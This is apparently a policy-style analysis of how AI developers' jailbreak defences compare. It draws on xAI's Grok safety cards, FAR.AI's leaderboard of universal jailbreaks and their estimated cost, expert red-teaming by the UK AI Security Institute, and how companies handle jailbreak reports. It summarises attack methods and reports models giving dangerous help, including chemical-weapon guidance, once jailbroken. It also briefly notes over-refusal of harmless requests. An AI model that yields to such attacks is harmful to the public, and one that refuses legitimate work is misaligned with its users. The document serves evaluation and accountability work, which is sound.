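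The two versions also give different test conditions for one pair of results. Grok 4.5 correctly answered 90.9% of questions on hazardous biology and 87.3% of those on hazardous chemistry. xAI ran these tests with the model's normal safeguards according to the first version, but without any according to the revision. The scores are identical in both, perhaps because the safeguards never interfered or because xAI described the test wrongly the first time. Anyone using the scores to estimate what hazardous knowledge the model would provide if its safeguards were bypassed needs to know which version is correct.

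### How a 0.73% failure rate can coexist with a $58 jailbreak

xAI says in the Grok 4.5 card that the model "stays robust" under intense attack, complying with only 0.73% of requests it should refuse. Fifteen days after the date on the card, FAR.AI published its leaderboard and estimated that an attacker could develop a jailbreak that worked in every category it tested for $58, or one that worked in cybersecurity for $24. Both results can be correct.

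The main reason is that xAI reports an average over its attempts, while a real attacker will use whatever works best. Suppose a company tries 1,000 jailbreaks on 100 dangerous requests each, which makes 100,000 attempts. A 0.73% success rate means that 730 of them succeeded. Nine of the jailbreaks could have worked on 80 requests each, for 720 successes, with the other ten scattered among the remaining 991 jailbreaks. FAR.AI would call all nine of them universal, because they worked on more than three quarters of the requests. In general, if every jailbreak is tried on the same requests, the largest possible share of universal ones is about:

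average success rate ÷ 0.75 = 0.0073 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1%

An average jailbreak success rate of 0.73% could still mean that almost one in every hundred jailbreaks is universal. A company that wanted to inform its readers would also publish the success rate of the best jailbreak.

Averages can hide a weak category in the same way. In a hypothetical test where 5% of the requests concerned cyberattacks, a model that complied with 7% of those and 0.4% of the rest would have an overall rate of 0.73%. xAI's own cyber test suggests something similar may have happened with Grok 4.5. With its safeguards on, the model complied with 7.8% of the requests it should have refused, more than ten times the headline rate. Some of those answers may have been harmless, because the test includes dual-use and borderline requests. Still, FAR.AI also found the model cheapest to break on cybersecurity, and a careful reader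 could have suspected that weakness from the card alone.

The attacks in xAI's test may also have been too familiar. Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in the general refusal test and 0.73% under attack, but the two tests use different requests, so this is weak evidence. The comparison is more direct in xAI's (2025) card for an earlier model, Grok 4.1, which lists jailbreaks as an addition to the ordinary refusal test. In its reasoning mode, that model answered 7% of the harmful requests without a jailbreak and only 2% with one, so it refused more often when attacked. Perhaps the model or its filters recognised the wording of well-known jailbreaks. xAI says it trained its filters partly on hostile inputs, which would help if the test used similar ones.

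The safeguards may differ between the company's test and the product. According to the card, Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters for severe harms, and the Grok 4.6 card says such filters run "on some deployment surfaces". A customer using the model through a programming interface can't tell from these statements which filters apply. The two testers may also have disagreed about what counts as a harmful answer. xAI hasn't published its jailbreak test, so outsiders can't determine how much each reason contributed.

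The results for the next model, Grok 4.6, give another reason for caution. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the failure rate on xAI's own set of standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but the rate on StrongREJECT, a public test from 2024, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, according to the Grok 4.6 card. A company that improves on its own test and gets worse on a public one may have fitted its safeguards to the attacks it already knew. xAI deserves credit for publishing both results, since it could have left out the second.

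xAI's 0.73% is modest evidence that the company made some safety effort, because it collected attacks and tested its model on them. The figure is almost no help in telling a weak effort from a technical limit. The same questions about the most effective attack, the weakest category and the attacks used in training apply to OpenAI's 91.5%.

### Outside graders

Some organisations try to turn company documents into grades. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies. The experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

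| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

In an earlier, narrower study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had outsiders attack its models. A company got a point for each "yes" backed by enough evidence in its own public documents. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their models'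 weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues largely accept the objection that their scores reward companies for what they publish rather than for how well they protect against harm. The companies had promised to make only some of the information public, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Scores can also be too generous, because a yes-or-no question about red teaming can give a weak exercise the same point as a thorough one. The study used documents published up to the end of 2024 and doesn't cover Grok, because xAI wasn't among the 16 companies.

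The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence, including news reports and safety test results. But ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which has little to do with whether its chatbot refuses weapons requests.

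The grades give the objection some support. Meta ranks above Z.ai overall and has a much better grade for its safety framework, but Z.ai does better on current harms, the area that includes most of the test results. That area also covers privacy, watermarks and military use, so the test results may not explain the difference. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same overall grade, although FAR.AI soon afterwards found many universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so newer models may explain part of that mismatch.

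Wang and colleagues reply that it is fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly and prominently and say they support transparency. They add that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits. More generally, a company with impressive test results gains from publishing them, so one with poor results is somewhat more likely to stay silent. This reasoning is stronger for information that is safe to reveal, such as failure rates, than for details that would help an attacker.

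The grader's views matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable defence of a model sold to a careful bank, but it doesn't address the risk from someone who downloads the model and adds no controls.

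The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to how a company handles dangerous requests. The index is more useful as a collection of evidence, because its appendix sets out what the institute found on each indicator. A reader can pick out the few indicators that concern safeguards.

### Promises that companies later weakened

Several companies once promised to stop if their models became too dangerous to control. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped such pledges. Its reviewers called this "moving goalpost" behaviour and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

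Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed that pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

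One argument for the change is that if one company stops and its competitors continue, the public may get equally dangerous models from developers with weaker safeguards. It is also more honest for a company to withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep than to leave it on its website. But competitors already existed when Anthropic made the original promise, and the new condition applies exactly when keeping the promise would hurt the company most. If each leading company will pause only when it has a comfortable lead, most will never have to pause.

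The change does not directly affect the classifiers that guard Claude, and the institute still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework. The change mainly affects how much weight to give any company's statements about what it would do in future. Those statements are weak evidence if the company can rewrite them before it has to act on them, even if it has the best record.

Revisions can also strengthen a framework. Under the current version, dated April 2026, Google DeepMind starts assessing some risks before they reach the critical level and protects models better against theft, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. Google DeepMind lists all four versions since May 2024 on its website, so outsiders can see what has changed. If a company publishes only its latest version, readers need saved copies of earlier ones to notice that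 it has dropped a promise.

### Laws that require publication

States are starting to require the largest AI developers to describe their safeguards publicly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. xAI (2025) says at the start of its previous framework that the document complies with the act. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

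In the European Union, developers can follow a code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the code, gives an idea of what following the code involves. A company should report on each model's safety, update those reports, decide who is responsible for each risk and give those people enough resources. xAI's June 2026 framework refers to the code repeatedly.

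Under these laws, a large developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards may be breaking the law, whereas in 2024 it was at most breaking a promise. But a company that must follow its own published rules also has a reason to make them hard to break. A lawyer would prefer "we may apply additional filters" to "we apply these filters to every request". This could explain some of the cautious wording in xAI's framework, though companies wrote vaguely about safety long before any law required them to publish anything about it.

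So far the laws seem to have led companies to publish more about their safeguards without being much more precise. The Future of Life Institute found that as the deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, some of which still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify what evidence would prove that a company has kept each commitment. For safeguards, a regulator could ask for the success rate of the strongest known attack in each category, the share of legitimate requests refused, and the exact version of the product the company tested.

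## Testing companies and risk categories under the same conditions

When each company chooses its own attacks, nobody can compare the results. Outside testers can avoid this problem by sending the same requests and attacks to several companies' models. It makes sense to start with plain requests, because a model that answers them has no safeguard for a jailbreak to defeat.

| Test | What failure suggests | What success suggests |
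|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Absent effort or a permissive policy | The company has some safeguard that works |
| Known public bypasses | Weak effort, if competitors' models resist | The company has the defences common among its competitors |
| New attacks by experts | Little, unless the model breaks much faster than others | The safeguards are strong, or the experts stopped too soon |

### Plain requests

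In July 2026 the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 models from developers around the world. Its testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. They asked each question only once, without a jailbreak. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned the user that the request was dangerous but still answered it. About a third of all answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass killing, beyond what an ordinary web search would find.

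Results this poor suggest that some developers have made little or no effort, but the pilot doesn't reliably show which ones. Developers had published the weights of 23 of the 27 models, and for two of those the testers used copies from which other people had deliberately removed the safety training. These copies complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, excluding the two would lower the share of requests that models failed to refuse outright from 43% to about 39%. Each model would also have received only about 92 requests, or three or four for each of the 26 kinds of misuse, which is too few to rank developers with much confidence.

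The testers also varied the reason users gave when asking for the same technical content. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research. Some developers may have decided to help researchers, so part of that increase could reflect a permissive policy. The 17% is much harder to defend, because those users had said they wanted to cause harm.

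Compliance also depended on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, avoiding detection and running autonomous operations. Much of this second group is dual-use, since journalists and activists also need to know how to avoid surveillance. A developer could reasonably let its model answer many of these questions, though probably not when the user has just announced an attack.

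The leading hosted models do far better on plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues sent 360 dangerous requests to four of them as part of FAR.AI's leaderboard tests. They sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Seven of the 15 requests Grok answered concerned radiological and nuclear threats. None of the four models answered any of the 180 requests that openly stated a harmful purpose.

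The researchers then asked each model whether each request was harmful. Only one of the 1,440 judgements, from Grok, was "safe". The researchers counted a blocked question as a judgement of "harmful". In these categories, all four companies have made some effort, and none seems to have decided that such requests are acceptable. The remaining explanations for any jailbreak are weak effort and a technical limit.

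That conclusion doesn't extend to other subjects, because a company that passes a plain-request test on weapons can still fail one on radicalisation. In the persuasion test by Kowal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, complied with almost every plain request to argue for an extreme position.

### FAR.AI's attacks on four leading models

To test known bypasses, FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Anyone could find some of them in about fifteen minutes with a search engine, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The researchers randomly combined the techniques into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from combinations that tend to work. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 attacks against each model.

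The 360 requests include 72 in each of five categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. In each category, half the requests are technical and ask for information with little or no legitimate use. Two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical, but the user's harmful purpose is obvious.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It tried each attack on eight requests per category. Attacks that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 others, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72, or 75%. Even an attack that succeeded on all 36 technical requests had to succeed on at least 18 of the 36 openly harmful ones, so a company can't easily blame its failure to block a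 universal attack on ambiguous questions.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

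The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be luck. Allowing for chance, the true rate in the random search is probably between 5% and 8% for Grok and between 1.1% and 2.8% for Gemini. A result of zero leaves some uncertainty too. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked against Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

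The true rate for Fable 5 and Sol is therefore probably below 0.3%. On these figures, universal jailbreaks are at least 21 times as common for Grok as for either of those models, and at least six times as common for Gemini.

The predecessors of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every attack when FAR.AI tested them two weeks earlier, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passed merely because one new model happened to do well.

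### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 jailbreak as working in every category, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one category. None of the jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

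FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol, so it couldn't calculate a cost per jailbreak. The $14,200 is instead its estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. The estimate is the same wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok in biology, so it reflects how thoroughly FAR.AI searched and can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than Sol.

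Dividing the headline figures suggests that the two strongest models cost at least 245 times as much to break as Grok (14,200 ÷ 58) and 51 times as much as Gemini (14,200 ÷ 278). But this compares numbers that FAR.AI calculated in different ways. Timm and colleagues also provide a stricter estimate, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and gives less weight to near-duplicates. Roughly, it is:

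cost = price per attempt × number of attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

Outside biology, this method gives prices of $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the category, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The strongest models then cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as Grok and 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the prices changed but the order of the models stayed the same.

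All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are useful for comparing models but not for estimating what a criminal would pay.

### How far to trust the results

An AI model graded the answers, checking whether each one complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the dangerous information. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of these grades by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the leaderboard probably understates the number of jailbreaks. Grading errors don't explain the gap between companies, because the staff found no successful jailbreaks in a sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

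Grading errors matter more in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successful attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 48 on average, below the required 54. Grading errors could explain some of the apparent strength in biology. But the grader can detect universal jailbreaks there, since FAR.AI used the same method to find ten for the older Grok 4.3. It probably also misses fewer clear successes than borderline ones.

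FAR.AI didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, told The Cognitive Revolution about a study in which researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then used jailbreaks to get answers. The jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. But Gleave added that newer research by Anthropic found almost no such loss in some recent models. A company therefore shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being useless.

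The leaderboard also leaves out over-refusal. Fable 5 blocked all of the plain dangerous requests before the model began to answer, and some of its resistance probably comes from blocking harmless requests too. A competitor therefore can't tell from the leaderboard alone whether it could match Fable 5 without losing legitimate users.

FAR.AI tested the models through their programming interfaces, so the scores may not apply to a company's own chatbot, which may have different filters. It also graded individual answers, so a company gets no credit for later banning the attacker's account. Gleave considers bans fairly weak protection at present because people can easily get new accounts from resellers.

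Finally, the results are from July 2026. They don't apply to GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Grok 4.6, which came out later.

### A minimum standard based on what competitors already do

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably get it to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. Fable 5 and Sol met the standard in July, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

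Timm and colleagues recommend only defences that companies have described publicly, and several developers already use them in their products. They advise monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, putting independent filters on requests and answers, training the model to put the company's rules above a user's instructions, and testing combinations of attacks. Gleave would monitor the model's reasoning and answer if he could have only one of these layers, because a jailbroken model usually still writes out the harmful thing it is about to do.

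This makes the standard a practical test for weak effort. A large company that fails it can't argue that nobody knows how to stop these attacks, since two competitors have stopped them.

The standard doesn't prove that a company could meet it quickly. The researchers write that developers can do so "simply by implementing best-practice defenses", but they also attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of testing and improvement. Anthropic first used its classifiers in a product in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences for its ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI also couldn't add the recommended defences to Grok or Gemini and test whether the models would then pass. Its claim that the weaknesses are fixable is a reasonable prediction based on what competitors have done.

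A company that passes version 1.0 of FAR.AI's standard has shown only that it resists the current set of attacks. It could still fail a later version, because FAR.AI plans to make the standard harder as attackers and defenders improve.

The leaderboard doesn't include open-weight models yet, because FAR.AI is still working out what it can fairly expect of developers who can't put filters around copies of their models that other people run.

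### Why Grok and Gemini resisted better in biology

Both weaker models did much better in biology than in the other risk categories. The random search found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology. The table uses FAR.AI's stricter cost estimate. It also gives, for both halves of the request set, the share of plain requests that the company blocked before the model began to answer.

| Category | Gemini: blocked in advance | Gemini: cost of a universal jailbreak | Grok: blocked in advance | Grok: cost of a universal jailbreak |
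|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 97–100% | Above $14,200 | 81–83% | Above $14,200 |
| Chemistry | 0–3% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 3–8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Google evidently had a filter that could stop nearly every plain biology request in the test, but it had no comparable filter in the other four categories. This is the best evidence on the leaderboard that a company could have blocked more dangerous requests than it did. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, drew a similar conclusion from the results. He doubted that Google and xAI lacked the know-how, or that questions about chemical weapons brought in enough revenue to explain the gap.

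Defences other than a filter in front of the model can also work. OpenAI blocked at most 3% of the plain chemistry requests in advance, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol in chemistry. A partial filter isn't enough, since Grok blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests and chemistry was still its cheapest category to break on this estimate.

Companies started with biology, and Gleave gave The Cognitive Revolution other reasons why they neglected chemistry, nuclear material and explosives. These categories may never have been any company's top priority. A safety team that wants to cover them still has to produce training data and perhaps find chemists to check it, and many of these teams are small.

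It also helps that the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has sorted biology questions into those that anyone may ask, those for trusted users and those that a model should never answer. In chemistry, international treaties publicly list the main weapons agents, so the sensitive part is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests had similar difficulty, agreeing less about chemistry and explosives than about the other categories. They noted that some requests could have legitimate uses if the user didn't state a purpose.

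But Gleave doesn't accept this as a full excuse, because every universal jailbreak also got answers to openly harmful requests. He concludes that the developers "haven't tried that hard" on those requests.

The year or so it takes to develop a safeguard is also a weak excuse for not having one. Anthropic published its classifier method in early 2025, roughly a year and a half before FAR.AI's test. A competitor that began work then could have had a safeguard ready by the test, at least in the categories where it was willing to make the effort. The excuse is stronger for cyberattacks, where Gleave says all the developers are now working hard and where blocking too many requests would hurt programmers.

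The two cost estimates differ on how badly protected cybersecurity is. It is Grok's cheapest category, at $24, under FAR.AI's simpler method, but the most expensive outside biology for both Grok and Gemini under the stricter one. The leaderboard therefore doesn't clearly support the idea that companies protect cybersecurity least because coding brings in so much money.

### How the companies replied

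Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results don't comprehensively assess Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that Google tests its models extensively against severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a journalist's request for comment.

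Shah's point about severity is reasonable because FAR.AI chose requests that were clearly harmful but avoided the most extreme scenarios, which companies may guard against better. It also didn't measure how much an attacker would gain from the answers. Google may have used its best safeguards for the worst cases and accepted more risk elsewhere.

But his reply doesn't affect the main comparison, because two competitors resisted the same attacks on the same requests. When asked, Google's own model also rated each of the 360 requests harmful, unless Google's filters blocked the question. If Google considers some of these failures minor, it could publish the scale it uses to decide. Gleave suggests that all developers publish their criteria so that outsiders can argue about the differences.

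FAR.AI has dealt with some of the companies it ranks before. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI attacked GPT-5 to help OpenAI and reported the results of a persuasion test to developers. It says OpenAI and Google then made fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that has worked with FAR.AI may already have seen some of its techniques, which could make the leaderboard easier to pass. FAR.AI also shared an uncensored version of the leaderboard report with the companies before publication so they could correct errors.

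Contact with FAR.AI can't fully explain the ranking, because Google had it too and still did badly. Google's fix for persuasion also seems not to have lasted, since the later Gemini 3 Pro did very badly in the persuasion test. A company that fixes one model after a complaint may still release the next one with a similar weakness.

FAR.AI has an interest in these results because it raises money for safety research, and Gleave argues that the results show a need for regulation. This is less of a concern because FAR.AI published its method. The researchers withheld details that would help attackers, but governments, AI developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version and check the work.

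### What expert attackers add

Experts with enough time can invent new attacks, so their results are the best evidence about technical limits. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested. It looks for attacks that produce answers almost as accurate as those of an unguarded model, which is a stricter requirement than FAR.AI's because FAR.AI's doesn't cover accuracy.

When the institute compared two models, the experts bypassed the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model took them more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The first would therefore have failed a test of known bypasses, which points to weak effort. The second model's safeguards may have been close to the best technically possible at the time, though seven hours isn't long for a determined attacker.

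Both of those tests covered biology, one of the best-defended categories, so the second model may have been much weaker in other categories. Even in biology, the institute found large differences between recent models from different companies. An attacker who fails with one product could still succeed with a competitor's, or by asking the same product about something else.

The UK AI Security Institute attributes such differences mostly to companies' effort, partly because model capability explained only 9.7% of the variation in resistance in its attack competition (R² = 0.097). That result gives little support to the idea that more capable models are naturally harder to jailbreak, which would let companies simply wait for safety to improve.

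That figure leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. Effort may not account for all of it, since a company could spend a lot on safeguards that work poorly. The kinds of request in the competition or chance may also have contributed. The institute gives no figures for companies' spending or staff, so outsiders can't test its conclusion directly.

The institute has other reasons for its conclusion. Resistance to jailbreaks in biology improved after several companies added new training methods and live monitoring and put more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks. The institute also works with leading developers to test their safeguards, so its staff probably know more about each company's effort than they publish. Its view deserves considerable weight as the judgement of experienced testers, although it is not a measurement of effort.

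FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5 and Sol is consistent with the institute's finding that experts can break every system, because FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks, while the institute's experts could keep working until something succeeded. FAR.AI's own experts also break the strongest models if they have weeks to do it. But Gleave says such a jailbreak is less useful than it once was, because the company can quickly retrain its filters once it notices the attack.

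Gleave has changed his mind about the technical limit as a result. For most of his ten years in this field, he expected attackers to keep winning. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when the task is to stop a model from giving long, detailed help with something clearly harmful. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating throughout the answer, while a monitor needs to detect the harmful content only once. He is much less optimistic about dual-use requests, which companies can't simply block.

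Cisco's report that its researchers got past ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges looks harder to reconcile with the leaderboard, but the two results could both be right. FAR.AI included some follow-up messages but wrote them in advance, while an attacker in a real conversation can adapt to the model's last reply. FAR.AI expects adaptive attacks to work better against strong models. Cisco's claim also doesn't establish that it found a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition. A buyer whose users hold long conversations with a model should ask for both prewritten and adaptive tests.

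FAR.AI has since tested an adaptive attack on Qoder, a programming tool outside the leaderboard. In September 2026 it reported that the attack had worked on 27 of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests. That is a serious weakness, but until someone tries an equivalent attack on competing coding tools, nobody can tell whether Qoder's developer made less effort than its rivals or whether they all have the same problem.

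## What a company does when safeguards cost it something

A test measures how well a company's safeguards work at one moment. The company's response to a bad result is better evidence of why they work well or badly. Any company can say it takes safety seriously, but fixing a bypass, hiring specialists or holding back a product costs money, and a company that doesn't value better safeguards has little reason to spend it.

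Suppose that restricting a dangerous feature would cost a company $50 million in sales and bring it $20 million through good publicity and fewer legal claims. A company indifferent to the harm would sell the feature to everyone, because restricting it would lose $30 million. If a company restricts it anyway, its managers probably value preventing the harm at $30 million or more. But if the publicity and legal savings were worth $60 million, an indifferent company would restrict the feature too, so an outsider couldn't infer a company's motives from that decision.

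Four kinds of conduct are worth checking, and absent effort, weak effort and a technical limit predict different things for each.

| Conduct | Absent effort | Weak effort | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a reported bypass | Nobody replies and the bypass stays open | The fix is slow, or blocks only the exact wording | The fix is quick and blocks related attacks, but people later find new ones |
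| Resources | Nobody is responsible for safeguards | A small team that other managers can overrule | Specialists with a real budget and the power to delay a launch |
| Launches | The company releases everything on schedule | It holds products back only under outside pressure | It restricts features it can't yet protect |
| Content that hurts the company itself | It blocks this content and ignores dangerous requests | It blocks this content much better than equally difficult dangerous requests | It fails about as often at both |

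### How companies handle reports of a bypass

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that xAI sent only an automated reply to a warning about a universal jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, had emailed the company's safety address in October 2025. He included screenshots with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises to take every report seriously.

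xAI may have fixed the weakness without writing back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a legal reason for such silence, which is that a written record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They don't report whether the jailbreak went on working. If it did, legal caution would explain the missing reply but not the missing fix.

In August 2026, they published a wider complaint that researchers have no reliable way to report jailbreaks. Some companies offer no official channel. Those that pay for reports usually require a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids the finder to talk about the work. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, has contacts at most developers, but even it finds that companies dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee a fix.

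Researchers may also lack legal protection. Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the company's usage policy. Many companies offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks. In the terms it published for its general bounty in May 2026, Anthropic puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them by email. The safe harbour in those terms covers research into "vulnerabilities" that follows the policy, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure of being protected.

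The companies' own terms largely support the complaint. In March, OpenAI opened a public bounty for AI safety problems but excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for universal jailbreaks in biology through a private programme, and in July it doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 on similar terms. Google excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. xAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address outside its paid programme, and Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content but excludes them from its bounty.

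| Programme | Pays for jailbreaks? | Who can report one? | What may the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 if universal | Accepted applicants | Nothing about the findings |
| Anthropic, biology | Up to $35,000 if universal | Accepted applicants | Only that the programme exists and that they took part, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity on Fable 5 | No | Anyone | The findings, once Anthropic agrees on the timing |
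| Google | No | Anyone, through feedback buttons in its products | Google says it doesn't try to control this |
| xAI | No | Anyone, by email | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Not for harmful content alone | Anyone, through its researcher portal | Not stated |

Meta is harder to classify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list it among the companies that explicitly exclude jailbreaks, while the Future of Life Institute credits it with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Meta's public terms don't mention jailbreaks, but they cover privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Meta can handle reports on a large scale. It received nearly 10,000 in 2024 and paid more than $2.3 million for almost 600 valid ones, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025).

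Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives the fullest reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of a bug bounty. It explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. It also explains that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and so who reported one first, and that a model may have an infinite number of them. The same prompt can also work once and then fail, so staff may not be able to reproduce an honest report.

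These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of the problem by paying only for a technique that gets a fixed list of questions answered. Google could do the same. It could also offer a proper reporting channel without paying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons and found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad answer, or to learn whether anyone had read the report.

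Excluding jailbreaks from a bounty is therefore weak evidence that a company neglects them, since it may pay professional testers instead, as several of these companies do. The size of the advertised reward doesn't reveal much either, because a company can offer a large sum and rarely pay it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only six rewarded reports in OpenAI's public safety programme, with a recent average reward of $250. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust, but OpenAI publishes too little about rejected reports for outsiders to check.

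### Why companies want secrecy

A company has a strong reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret, since anyone who reads about it can use it. The test questions and the answers the jailbreak produced may also be dangerous in themselves.

The reasons for keeping a jailbreak secret become weaker once the company has fixed it, yet Anthropic's biology agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks. An old technique might still work on a competitor's model, which would justify some delay before disclosure. But the competitor would need to know about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements may not let the finder tell anyone else. They propose letting finders warn governments and other affected companies at once, and describe their work in general terms after the problem is fixed or a set waiting period has passed.

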